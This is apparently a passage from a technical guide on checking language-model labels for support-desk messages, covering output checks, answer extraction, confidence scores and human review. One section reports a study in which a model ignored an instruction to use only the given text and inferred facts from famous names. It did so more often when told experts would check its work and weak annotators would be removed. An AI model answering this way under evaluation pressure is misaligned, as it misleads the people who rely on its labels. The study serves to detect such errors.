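Suppose the support desk asks for a JSON object with two fields, a label and a short quotation from the message that supports it. The software could then run these checks:

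```
check(message, response, attempt):
    remove any code fence around the response
    if the response is not JSON with the fields "label" and "quote":
        if attempt = 1: RETRY with an error message
        otherwise: SEND TO A PERSON
    label = the "label" field in lower case, without outer spaces
    if label is not in the label set:
        if label is on a list of known variants:
            replace it with the permitted label and record the REPAIR
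        otherwise: SEND TO A PERSON
    if "quote" is empty or does not occur in the message:
        SEND TO A PERSON
    ACCEPT the label
```

The table shows what happens to four responses to "It still hasn't gone through. Can you sort this out?", assuming "payments" is on the list of variants.

| Response | Result of the checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `Sorry about that! What is your order number?` | Not JSON | Retry, then a person if the second attempt also fails |
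| `{"label": "Payments", "quote": "hasn't gone through"}` | Known variant of *billing*; quotation found | Repaired and accepted |
| `{"label": "billing", "quote": "my card was declined"}` | Valid label; quotation not found | Sent to a person |
| `{"label": "billing", "quote": "still hasn't gone through"}` | Valid label; quotation found | Accepted |

The checks catch the off-task reply and the fabricated quotation. They accept the other two responses, although the message doesn't specify what hasn't gone through.

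The procedure allows only one retry because repeated attempts can replace a useful failure with an unsupported label. Suppose the model answers a vague message with a question 80% of the time and with a label 20% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one label is 49% after three attempts (1 − 0.8³) and 89% after ten. Even one retry raises it from 20% to 36%, so the software should also keep the first response. Retries are better suited to format errors. If each attempt on a clear message has a 5% chance of failing, solely because of format errors, three independent attempts will all fail for only one message in 8,000 on average.

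*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) suggests using a model for labeling only if its rate of invalid predictions is consistently low. The paper counted a document as invalid only if all three of a model's scores for it were out of range. The suggestion is sensible as long as the rate also includes invalid first attempts.

### Finding the label in free text

If the model answers in plain text, the software has to search the response for a label. Cook and Song's rule of searching for the longest labels first separates "very positive" from "positive", but doesn't help with negation. If the labels are "toxic" and "not toxic", the response "This isn't toxic" contains only the label "toxic", so the search records the opposite of what the response means.

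A response with several labels forces a choice between the first match and the last, and each rule fails on some responses.

| Response | First match | Last match | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options are billing, delivery and technical. I choose technical. | billing | technical | technical |
| technical, not billing | technical | billing | technical |
| billing. On reflection, delivery. | billing | delivery | delivery |
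| This isn't a billing problem. | billing | billing | No label given |

Published systems differ in how they handle responses that contain more than one possible answer. On multiple-choice tests, *EffGen* (2026) takes the first option letter in the final answer, while *ABCD* (2026) takes the last match for each of its search patterns. Pourhanifeh and colleagues rejected any response that gave one set of labels and then a different one. Rejecting these responses loses some readable answers but avoids guessing which labels are the model's final answer.

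When the search for an answer in a response fails, *ABCD* picks an option at random. On a question with ten options, that guess is right a tenth of the time, so some unreadable responses count as correct. For short written answers, *EffGen* accepts a response that differs from the reference by up to two single-character edits. Applied to labels, that rule would treat "legal" and "illegal" as the same.

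Stroligo and colleagues tested whether trained classifiers extract answers better than string matching. They collected language models' responses to a psychological questionnaire with five-point scales, school science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro exam questions with two to ten options. People labeled each response with the option it gave, or "none" if it gave no clear option.

The string-matching program splits each option into parts, so "3. sometimes" becomes "3" and "sometimes", and searches the response for whole words and numbers. An option's score is the fraction of its parts that appear in the response. The program picks the option with the highest score, or "none" if options tie or nothing matches. The trained classifiers were four versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, each trained on more than 30,000 examples. One had a separate "none" class, and the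 other three returned "none" when their uncertainty passed a cutoff.

| Method | Questionnaire (1,068 responses) | Science (481) | MMLU-Pro (498) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| Classifier with a "none" class | 90% | 83% | 65% |
| Three classifiers with a cutoff | 88–89% | 86–88% | 60–62% |
| *Share of responses marked "none"* | *10%* | *3%* | *22%* |

String matching did best on all three sets. The classifiers with a cutoff caught no invalid responses in the science and MMLU-Pro sets, so they couldn't have scored above 78% on MMLU-Pro. The researchers chose each cutoff to maximize performance on the test responses themselves. For these two sets, the best cutoffs were between 0.98 and 1 on a scale that ends at 1, which practically turned detection off. Tuning an extractor for overall accuracy can therefore make it worse at finding invalid outputs.

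String matching also makes errors. The response "1. sometimes" contains half of "3. sometimes" and a quarter of "1. never or seldom", so the basic scoring rule would return "3. sometimes", although the correct label under the annotation rules is "none". The program's extra heuristics may catch this case. The figures probably overstate the performance of every method, because the researchers discarded responses on which the annotators disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, this removed about 1% of the questionnaire responses but roughly a fifth of those for MMLU-Pro.

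The prompt had a large effect on how hard it was to extract answers from the responses. String matching correctly extracted the answer from every Gemini 3 Pro response on the questionnaire and the science questions, where the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the listed options and responses averaged about six tokens. On MMLU-Pro, the prompt contained no instructions, the same model's responses averaged 86 tokens, and string matching's accuracy fell to 74%. A support desk that asks for only a label should get results closer to those on the questionnaire and science questions.

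A user can test an extractor by reading a sample of responses beside the extracted labels. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked 100 outputs per model this way and found that its search patterns were right at least 98% of the time, counting a blank as right when the model gave no answer. With two errors in 100, the true error rate could be as high as 7%. *LogicSkills* (2026) used a second language model as the extractor and estimated its accuracy at 98–99%, also from 100 cases, but a person read only 15 of them. In the one clear error, the model being tested revised its answer partway through the response and the extractor missed the change.

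### Matching quotations to the text

Searching the message for a quotation is a simple way to catch fabricated evidence, but an exact search also rejects quotations in which the model has corrected a typing error. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (2026) tested a pattern check on measurements that models had extracted from heart examination reports. The models had correctly fixed typing errors in some values, but the patterns didn't recognize the mistyped originals in the reports, so the check slightly reduced the share of measurements found.

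Allowing approximate matches solves this problem but creates another. Cory and Küpper (2026), in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, used language models to find personal data, such as email addresses, in the messages that apps send to servers. When scoring the results, they accepted an extracted value if its similarity to the reference value was above 0.8. Their measure is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both strings. Suppose the support desk used the same rule for quotations and the model quoted "has gone through" from a message that says "hasn't gone through". All 16 characters of the quotation match, and the original has 19, so the similarity is

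$$\frac{2 \times 16}{16 + 19} = 0.91$$

The rule would accept a quotation that reverses the customer's meaning. A safer procedure ignores differences in capitalization, spacing and quotation marks, and sends any other near match to a person for review.

Quotations also help the people who review the labels. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) compared models' labels for laboratory tests with those in public databases. The team's senior annotator revised several of their own labels after seeing the evidence a model had cited.

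### Replacing an invalid label with the nearest valid one

A list of known variants can't cover everything a model might write. Cory and Küpper's software first checks the JSON structure and then the labels, and it replaces an invalid label $l$ with the permitted label closest in meaning:

$$\mathrm{correct}(l) = \arg\max_{l' \in L} \cos\big(\phi(l), \phi(l')\big)$$

Here $\phi$ turns a label into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for phrases with similar meanings. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software replaces the label only if the cosine exceeds a fixed threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give. Otherwise it discards the label or queries the model again.

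This method works well for harmless variations such as "Date of Birth" for "Date of birth". It is riskier when the invalid label has a meaning that no valid label covers. Suppose a model must label film reviews *positive* or *negative*, but answers "mixed" for "The acting was superb, but the plot made no sense." If "mixed" has a similarity of 0.64 to "positive" and 0.61 to "negative", the method will replace it with *positive* at a threshold of 0.60. Among 1,000 reviews with 500 labeled *positive*, 450 *negative* and 50 "mixed", this would raise the reported share of positive reviews from 50% to 55%.

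A higher threshold would prevent this replacement but might also reject good synonyms. The software could also require the closest label to score higher than the second closest by a margin such as 0.1, which would rule out a replacement for "mixed". But a margin doesn't help when the wrong label is clearly the closest. For example, "Account problem" might be much closer to *billing* than to *technical*, even when the customer has forgotten a password.

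Cory and Küpper did not measure how often their repairs were right. They tested a second review, in which the same model looked for missing or wrong annotations, but it did not consistently improve the results. On the hardest of their three label sets, the F1 score for detecting types of data fell from 0.918 to 0.908. They suggest that the model repeated its assumptions when it reviewed its work.

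### What happens to the failures

Some messages still have no label after these checks. How they are handled affects the accuracy score, as the first section showed, and can also change estimates of how common each category is.

In a hypothetical example, the support desk wants to know what share of 1,000 messages is about billing. Of the 800 clear messages, 320 are about billing. Of the 200 vague ones, 140 are about billing, which staff learn by asking the customers. The true share is therefore 460 messages, or 46%. The model returns no valid label for 5% of the clear messages and 50% of the vague ones, which makes 140 failures, 86 of them about billing. The example assumes that every valid label is right, to isolate the effect of the failures.

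| Treatment of the 140 failures | Messages counted as *billing* | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 374 of 860 | 43.5% |
| Label them all *technical* | 374 of 1,000 | 37.4% |
| Label them all *billing*, the most common label | 514 of 1,000 | 51.4% |
| Have staff ask each customer | 460 of 1,000 | 46.0% |

If $f$ is the share of messages that fail, $p_v$ the share of billing among valid outputs and $p_f$ the share among failures, the error from dropping the failures is

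$$f\,(p_v - p_f) = 0.14 \times (0.435 - 0.614) = -0.025$$

Dropping failures is harmless if they have the same mix of categories as the rest, and the error can never exceed the failure rate. Staff can correct the error without resolving all 140 failures. If they followed up a random 50 and found that 31 were about billing, they would estimate billing's share as (374 + 0.62 × 140)/1,000, or 46.1%.

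Comparisons between groups are more easily distorted. Suppose 46% of messages are about billing among both email users and app users, but app users write more briefly, so the model fails on 20% of their messages and only 2% of the emails. If half of the failures in each group are about billing and the software labels every failure *technical*, the estimates are 45% for email and 36% for the app, a nine-point difference that comes entirely from how failures are handled. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls such error systematic, as opposed to random error, which pushes labels in no consistent direction. For a linear regression on model-generated labels to be unbiased, the labeling errors must average zero within every combination of the explanatory variables, according to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026).

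Real failures cluster on certain texts. GPT-4o's failures were on Polish texts, very short texts and questions. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* also reports three failures by Anthropic's Claude, all on texts that named famous actors, which triggered its copyright protections. The study had 5,217 texts, so labeling the failures as negative had a negligible effect on the overall results, but the same choice could matter in a study of short questions.

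### How analysis choices change conclusions

The choice of model and prompt can also change a study's conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this using 13 million labels that 18 models produced for 37 social science labeling tasks. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, they compared the result from human labels with the result from each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the two results disagreed about whether a difference was statistically significant, or about its direction.

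The error rate was about 31% for the best models, 50% for the smallest and 53% for random labels. This rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed. A researcher free to choose among the models and prompts could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real one, or 69.7% when choosing among only the seven best models.

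Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a tiny change in an estimate can switch a result from significant to not significant. In 34% to 42% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, the estimates from human and model labels did not differ significantly. The tests also covered only models from 2024 and 2025.

Baumann and colleagues excluded any combination of model, task and prompt in which more than 1% of outputs were unreadable, and they removed texts on which human annotators disagreed. Their results therefore mostly reflect differences among valid labels on fairly clear texts, and don't show how much damage invalid outputs do. They recommend that researchers fix the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. The same advice makes sense for how researchers handle invalid outputs, since dropping and relabeling them gave estimates from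 37% to 51% in the support-desk example.

### Unsupported labels that pass every check

All these checks detect only visible errors, so an unsupported label passes if it has the right form and comes with a real quotation. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) show that even checking the facts may not help. They wrote short texts using the names of 995 public figures, such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". They asked three models for each person's occupation, age bracket and country, and told them to use only the text and to answer "cannot_determine" if it gave no evidence.

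Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave that answer for these three fields. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%, but never did so for matched invented names. It assigned 359 specific labels to the famous names, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the public figure. Every label was on the permitted list. A model asked for supporting evidence could have quoted the name "Sheryl Crow" from the text, and a reviewer who looked up the singer would have approved the label.

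The problem got worse when the prompt said that experts would check the labels and that annotators with low accuracy would be removed. The rate for occupations rose from 17.0% to 25.7%. Replacing each name with "[PERSON]" before labeling reduced the rate to zero, and so did a reminder that the person might only share a famous name. Both remedies require knowing what misleads the model. For example, the text "It still hasn't gone through" contains no name to replace, and the label *billing* would pass every check in the procedure.

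## Using confidence and repeated answers to find unsupported labels

A support desk can't have people reread every message, but it can have them reread the ones with the most doubtful labels. To find these, it can use a confidence score, a number that indicates how likely each label is to be right. Other methods examine the message itself for signs that it is ambiguous or fits no label.

### Four ways to compute a confidence score

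The simplest way to get a confidence score is to request it in the prompt as a second JSON field. The model might then return *billing* with a confidence of 85%. Cook and Song also tried a scale of five phrases, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which they converted to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

With repeated sampling, the software runs the same prompt several times and uses the share of answers that give the most common label as the confidence. If seven of ten answers are *billing*, the confidence is 70%.

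A true-or-false check uses a second prompt containing the original instructions, the message, the chosen label and a question about whether the label is correct. The software then divides the probability of "True" as the next token by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, the confidence is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

The last method uses the prefix tree from constrained decoding. The confidence in a label is its share of the total probability of all permitted labels. In the earlier film review example, the confidence in "positive" was 44%.

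Every extra token multiplies a label's probability by another number below 1, which puts long labels at a disadvantage. A common correction takes the $n$th root of each probability, where $n_y$ is the number of tokens in label $y$:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/n_y}}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y' \mid x)^{1/n_{y'}}}$$

If the token that ends the response is ignored, the correction raises the score of the two-token label "very positive" from 0.12 to 0.35. The score of "positive" stays at 0.20, so "very positive" now wins, with a confidence of 42%. Such reversals must have been rare or harmless in Cook and Song's tests, because the correction left average accuracy with plain-text labels unchanged. Cook and Song also introduced a shortcut that scores only the tokens where labels branch. It ranked labels about as well and needed 88% to 96% fewer steps on the three largest label sets.

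### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures how well a confidence score ranks right labels above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort the labels into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If labels with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, that group has a gap of 20 percentage points.

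A confidence score can do well on calibration error but fail on AUROC. If a model labels 72% of messages correctly and gives every label a confidence of 72%, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't be used to find the errors.

The table gives results from Cook and Song, averaged over five data sets and nine of their eleven models (all but the two small Llama models).

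| Confidence score | AUROC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated phrase, after the label | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| True-or-false check | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Label probabilities | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Label probabilities, corrected for length, branching tokens only | 0.754 | 0.185 |

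All methods based on token probabilities, including the true-or-false check, had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and sampling. The five-phrase scale was the best calibrated but ranked labels slightly worse than percentages, probably because it allows only five values. Even with an AUROC of 0.76, the wrong label ranks higher in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong label.

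Scores differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Sampling scored 0.673 for Qwen 3.5 4B, well above the score for that model's stated confidence, but only 0.515 for Gemma 4 31B, which gave nearly the same answer every time. A higher temperature might have produced more variety, but Cook and Song tried only 0.5. For Llama 3.2 1B, the true-or-false check scored 0.473, slightly worse than chance.

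Gemma 4 31B also shows why label probabilities shouldn't be taken at face value when setting a review threshold. It was right 80% of the time, and its label probabilities had a calibration error of 0.19, which implies an average confidence of about 99%. The probabilities still ranked its labels fairly well (AUROC 0.76). Reviewing every label below 90% would probably have flagged few of its errors, but reviewing the lowest-scoring fifth could have worked. Cook and Song suggest rescaling the probabilities with a small set of labeled texts, which should improve calibration without harming the ranking.

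Users of commercial models often can't compute the better scores. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models through online services, none of which returned usable token probabilities. Stated confidence is sometimes well calibrated in strong models. The best of the 19, a Claude model, had a median calibration error of 0.066 across the tasks.

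Decision models avoid the problem because they return a probability for every label. Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe, had an AUROC of 0.80 in Cook and Song's tests, about the same as their best open model. Ibrahim and Zaki expected that on the median task Jev would be right at least 85% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or higher. The actual figure was 81.5%, and only 37.6% of texts reached that confidence. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, 38.3% of its high-confidence labels were right, compared with a base rate of 37.1%. A desk therefore has to test a confidence score on its own messages before relying on it.

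### Errors in general and unsupported labels

These results cover errors of every kind. As with accuracy, an unsupported label counts as right if it matches the reference answer, so a good confidence score should rank it high. Two of Cook and Song's data sets include texts that fit no ordinary label, for which the correct answer is "out of scope" or "not enough info", but the published averages combine the results for these texts with the rest.

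A confidence check should flag the message "It still hasn't gone through" if the model splits its probability between *billing* and *technical*. But if the model settles on one reading, as *Why Don't You Know?* found with ambiguous questions, the label gets a high confidence score and nobody reviews it.

Cook and Song leave unreadable answers out of their sampling scores, which also discards useful evidence. Suppose seven of ten responses to a vague message ask for an order number and the other three are *billing*. The confidence in *billing* is 100% if the seven are left out and 30% if they are counted. This choice probably made little difference in Cook and Song's tests, because their models seldom gave unreadable answers, but it could matter for a desk with many vague messages. Software should therefore record the share of unreadable answers as well as the label mass.

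### When the model repeats its mistake

Agreement among repeated answers is good evidence only if the answers could have differed. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier says yes to 15% of the items where the correct answer is no. If its errors were independent from one run to the next, it would say yes ten times in a row to only about six in a billion of those items, and ten yeses would practically prove that the correct answer was yes. But a model that misreads a message once will usually misread it again.

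*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measured how strongly repeated answers depend on each other. Seven open models judged whether proposed answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. The paper expresses the dependence as a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all ratings of an item are the same. With $N$ ratings, the equivalent number of independent ratings is

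$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

On the main set of 150 items, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More sampling hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent ratings, $N_{\text{eff}}$, can never exceed $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.8$, ten ratings are equivalent to 1.22 independent ones, and a thousand to 1.25. Larger models were not noticeably less consistent in their mistakes.

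The dependence also misleads a standard statistical method, the latent class model, which estimates error rates without any human labels. It treats the true answer as hidden. If $\theta$ is the share of items whose true answer is yes, $\varepsilon_0$ the rate of wrong yeses and $\varepsilon_1$ the rate of wrong noes, then the number of yeses $k$ for an item follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

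$$k \sim (1-\theta)\,\mathrm{Bin}(N, \varepsilon_0) + \theta\,\mathrm{Bin}(N, 1-\varepsilon_1)$$

The method finds the values of $\theta$, $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ that best fit the counts. Real counts cluster at 0 and 10, so the estimated error rates are close to zero. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set, the method underestimated the total error rate, $\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1$, every time, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrong "yes" answers never contained the value computed from human labels.

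The paper's remedy, a beta-binomial model, gives each item its own probability of receiving a yes and estimates $\rho$ along with the error rates. On the main set, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrong yeses contained the true value about 90% of the time, mostly because they were about twelve times wider. The model better reflects the uncertainty about how many labels are wrong, but it can't recover information that the ratings don't contain. In a simulation, one rating per item gave the right answer 86% of the time. A majority vote over ten ratings raised that to 99.6% when errors were independent, but barely helped when $\rho$ was 0.9.

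Human labels improve estimates of totals more than ratings of single items. Where the model accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones, adding human labels for a tenth of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of yeses from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The added labels did not make the ratings better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The human-labeled sample matched the true mix of answers, so an ordinary random sample would probably reduce the error less.

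The numbers may differ for short customer messages, since checking answers is a different task, but the same problem should occur there too. If a model interprets "it" as a payment every time, ten samples will give *billing* a confidence of 100%.

A model's labels are more likely to vary between answers if the prompt changes too. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, used a small Qwen model to label training data for a conventional classifier, then replaced the doubtful labels with human ones. On political manifestos, the classifier was 71.5% accurate with only the model's labels and 83.6% with only human labels. Accuracy was still only 71.1% when they replaced the labels for which the model's probabilities were most evenly spread, but it rose to 81.6% when they replaced those that changed when the prompt contained different worked examples.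 The two methods may have replaced different numbers of labels, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The second method also needs several answers per text.

### Small changes that reveal ambiguity

Changing the message instead of the prompt tests the text more directly. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made small edits to questions and measured whether the answers became less consistent. They used fixed rules to replace a word with a synonym, expand "who's" to "who is", change "who" to "which person", or add an opening such as "Hey so". They then collected answers to the original and edited questions, used another model to judge which answers agreed, and computed one score for how much they varied.

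The rules are deliberately crude because a language model might remove the ambiguity that the test is supposed to find. For example, it might rephrase "It still hasn't gone through" as "My payment still hasn't gone through". In one experiment with questions about pictures, letting a model paraphrase lowered the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. The answers also varied less than they did with no rewording.

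Here AUROC measures how well a score separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. The rule-based method averaged 0.62 to 0.64 on four data sets, depending on the model, while the best alternative averaged 0.57 to 0.59. The rule-based method did best on pictures, reaching 0.79 on one set, and ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 on the two sets of text questions. Asking the models whether a text question was ambiguous did little better than chance, with scores between 0.50 and 0.55.

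Even the best result would create a lot of work for a support desk. On that set of picture questions, the method missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. At the same rates, a desk where 500 of 10,000 messages are ambiguous would flag 348 of them and about 2,400 clear ones, so only one flagged message in eight would be ambiguous.

Many of the missed questions had the same cause as false agreement in repeated sampling: the model kept choosing the same object in the picture despite the edits. The study didn't include text classification, where software could compare labels directly and wouldn't need a second model to judge agreement.

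### Passing doubtful messages to a second model

A system can also send doubtful messages to a model that can decline to assign a label. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with DistilBERT, a small conventional classifier. The system measures the error in reconstructing a new message's numerical representation from those of the training messages. If the error exceeds a threshold, a version of Llama 3.1 8B receives the classifier's three most likely intents and chooses one of them or "out of scope".

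The researchers trained Llama to reject out-of-scope messages without collecting any. Each training message appeared twice, once with the classifier's top three intents and the correct answer, and once with three wrong intents and the answer "out of scope". The second version resembles the tests that remove the correct label, but it is used for training.

With a low threshold, which sends many messages to Llama, the system identified 74% to 84% of out-of-scope messages in three public collections from real chatbots. Depending on the threshold and the collection, the first stage failed to send 2% to 30% of out-of-scope messages to Llama because they looked familiar enough.

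When Llama received every one of the company's own messages, training raised the share of out-of-scope messages it caught from 40% to 70%. About half of its "out of scope" answers were wrong both before and after training. Training worsened results on some of the public data. In one collection, accuracy on ordinary messages fell from 80.6% to 74.3%.

This design suits "Are you hiring drivers?" better than "It still hasn't gone through", which is within the desk's scope but doesn't say what the problem is. The second model would also need an "unclear" option and training examples for it.

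The second model can also improve ordinary labels. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's confident labels and sent the rest to a language model. The combination was at least as accurate as the language model alone, at a quarter to half of the cost.

### Generating the text back from the label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, proposes checking a label by running the task in reverse. A language model receives the label and a broad description of the text's subject, style and length, and writes many new texts to match. The method measures the average similarity in meaning between the original and these texts, then repeats the measurement with generated texts in place of the original. The label fails if the original's average similarity is lower than almost all the others.

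The result counts only if the model also gives the generated texts their intended label at least 90% of the time and texts generated from different labels are clearly different. On a five-level sentiment scale, the model gave the label "mostly negative" to only 5% to 7% of the texts written to fit it, so the check couldn't validate that label.

Two of Hansen's examples are close to unsupported labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the label "negative" to a sarcastic exchange about mortgage rates in which several people talk past each other. The check rejected that label but accepted it for a single comment from the exchange. It also rejected "forward-looking" for that comment, which refers to past, present and future rates.

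The check can reject correct labels and may also accept wrong ones. It rejected "technological developments" as a topic of a bank's earnings call, although the speaker mentioned new technology. In a larger test on 200 sentences from financial news, 82% of labels passed where the human annotators had all agreed, and 68% passed where fewer had agreed. When the model had chosen "positive" and people had chosen "neutral", about half of the labels still passed. Hansen suggests that people had overlooked information that could move a share price, but the check may equally have accepted wrong labels, and it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

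It might not catch the support desk's problem either. Messages generated from *billing* could easily include "My payment still hasn't gone through", which is very similar to the original. The desk could run the check for all three labels and treat the message as ambiguous if more than one passes, but no one seems to have tested this. Generating a hundred or more texts per label would also take too much computation for routine use.

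### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Cost per message | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text output | A few extra tokens | Some errors; well calibrated in some strong models | Errors the model states with confidence |
| Repeated sampling | Text output | About ten answers | Labels that vary from run to run | Mistakes the model repeats |
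| Changed prompt examples | Text output | Several answers | Labels that depend on the prompt | Mistakes that survive every prompt |
| True-or-false check | Token probabilities | One more short answer | More errors than stated confidence | Mistakes the model also makes when checking |
| Label probabilities | Token probabilities for all labels | From one step to a full pass through the tree | More errors than stated confidence | Ambiguous texts on which the model settles on one label |
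| Small changes to the text | Text output | Five answers plus one per edit | Some ambiguous texts | Readings that no edit changes |
| Second model with "out of scope" | A second model, ideally trained for the task | One more answer for doubtful messages | Texts that fit no label | Texts that look familiar to the first model |
| Generating text from the label | Text output and a similarity model | A hundred or more generated texts | Labels that don't match the text's overall meaning | Labels that are one of several good fits |

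Label probabilities are the obvious first choice for an open model because they rank labels well and take little compute. A desk using a commercial model without token probabilities could combine the model's stated confidence with a second answer from a differently worded prompt. No study here compares all eight methods on the same texts or measures how many unsupported labels they find in ordinary text classification.

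### Choosing which labels people review

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes review based on confidence as the dominant way to divide labeling between people and language models. In an invented example, the support desk's model has labeled 10,000 messages, and 2,000 of the labels are wrong, including the unsupported ones. The AUROC is 0.76, the same as for label probabilities in Cook and Song's tests.

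| Confidence | Labels | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 2,000 | 1,050 | 950 |
| 70% to 90% | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 90% or more | 6,000 | 5,550 | 450 |

If people read every message labeled with confidence below 70%, they read 2,000 messages, find 950 errors and miss 1,050. With a threshold of 90%, they read 4,000 messages, find 1,550 errors and miss 450. Reading 4,000 randomly chosen messages would find only about 800 errors. Reviewers read about two messages for each error in the lowest-confidence group, three in the middle group and thirteen in the highest, so at some point further review is not worth their time.

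Suppose that 500 of the errors are unsupported labels on vague messages, and that the model chose one reading with at least 90% confidence for 300 of them. The higher threshold then finds 90% of the ordinary errors but only 40% of the unsupported labels, a difference that the overall AUROC would not show.

Training a small classifier on a language model's labels, often done to save money, can make confident errors more common. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers for hate speech on TikTok. Among classifiers trained on human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 11% to 39% among those trained on labels from language models.

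Randomly checking labels above the confidence threshold can reveal errors that the threshold misses. If people also read 5% of the 6,000 high-confidence labels, they would check 300 more messages and find about 22 errors. Since they would be checking one label in 20, this suggests roughly 450 errors among the 6,000. About 15 of the 22 would be unsupported labels, so the desk would learn that vague messages are its main remaining problem.

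Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random checks to adjust the threshold as messages arrive. The desk chooses the share of errors it will tolerate missing, $\alpha$, the probability of a random check, $\gamma$, and a step size, $\eta$. An error found below the threshold lowers it by $\eta\alpha$, and an error found by a random check raises it by

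$$\eta\,\frac{1-\gamma-\alpha}{\gamma}$$

With $\alpha = 0.20$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.01$, these changes are 0.002 and 0.15. The upward change is much larger because each error found by a random check represents many that nobody saw. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of missed errors differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1/\eta + 1/\gamma)$ divided by the expected number of errors. For 2,000 expected errors, that limit is 120/2,000, or 6 percentage points, so the desk would miss between 14% and 26% of them on average. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless, though people would then have to read far more messages.

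The proof assumes that reviewers recognize every error they see, which is doubtful for unsupported labels. A reviewer who reads "It still hasn't gone through" next to the label *billing* may accept the label, and *Double Triangle Annotation* cites research in which annotators deferred to a model's suggestions. Reviewers should therefore label each message before they see the model's answer, with "unclear" as an option.
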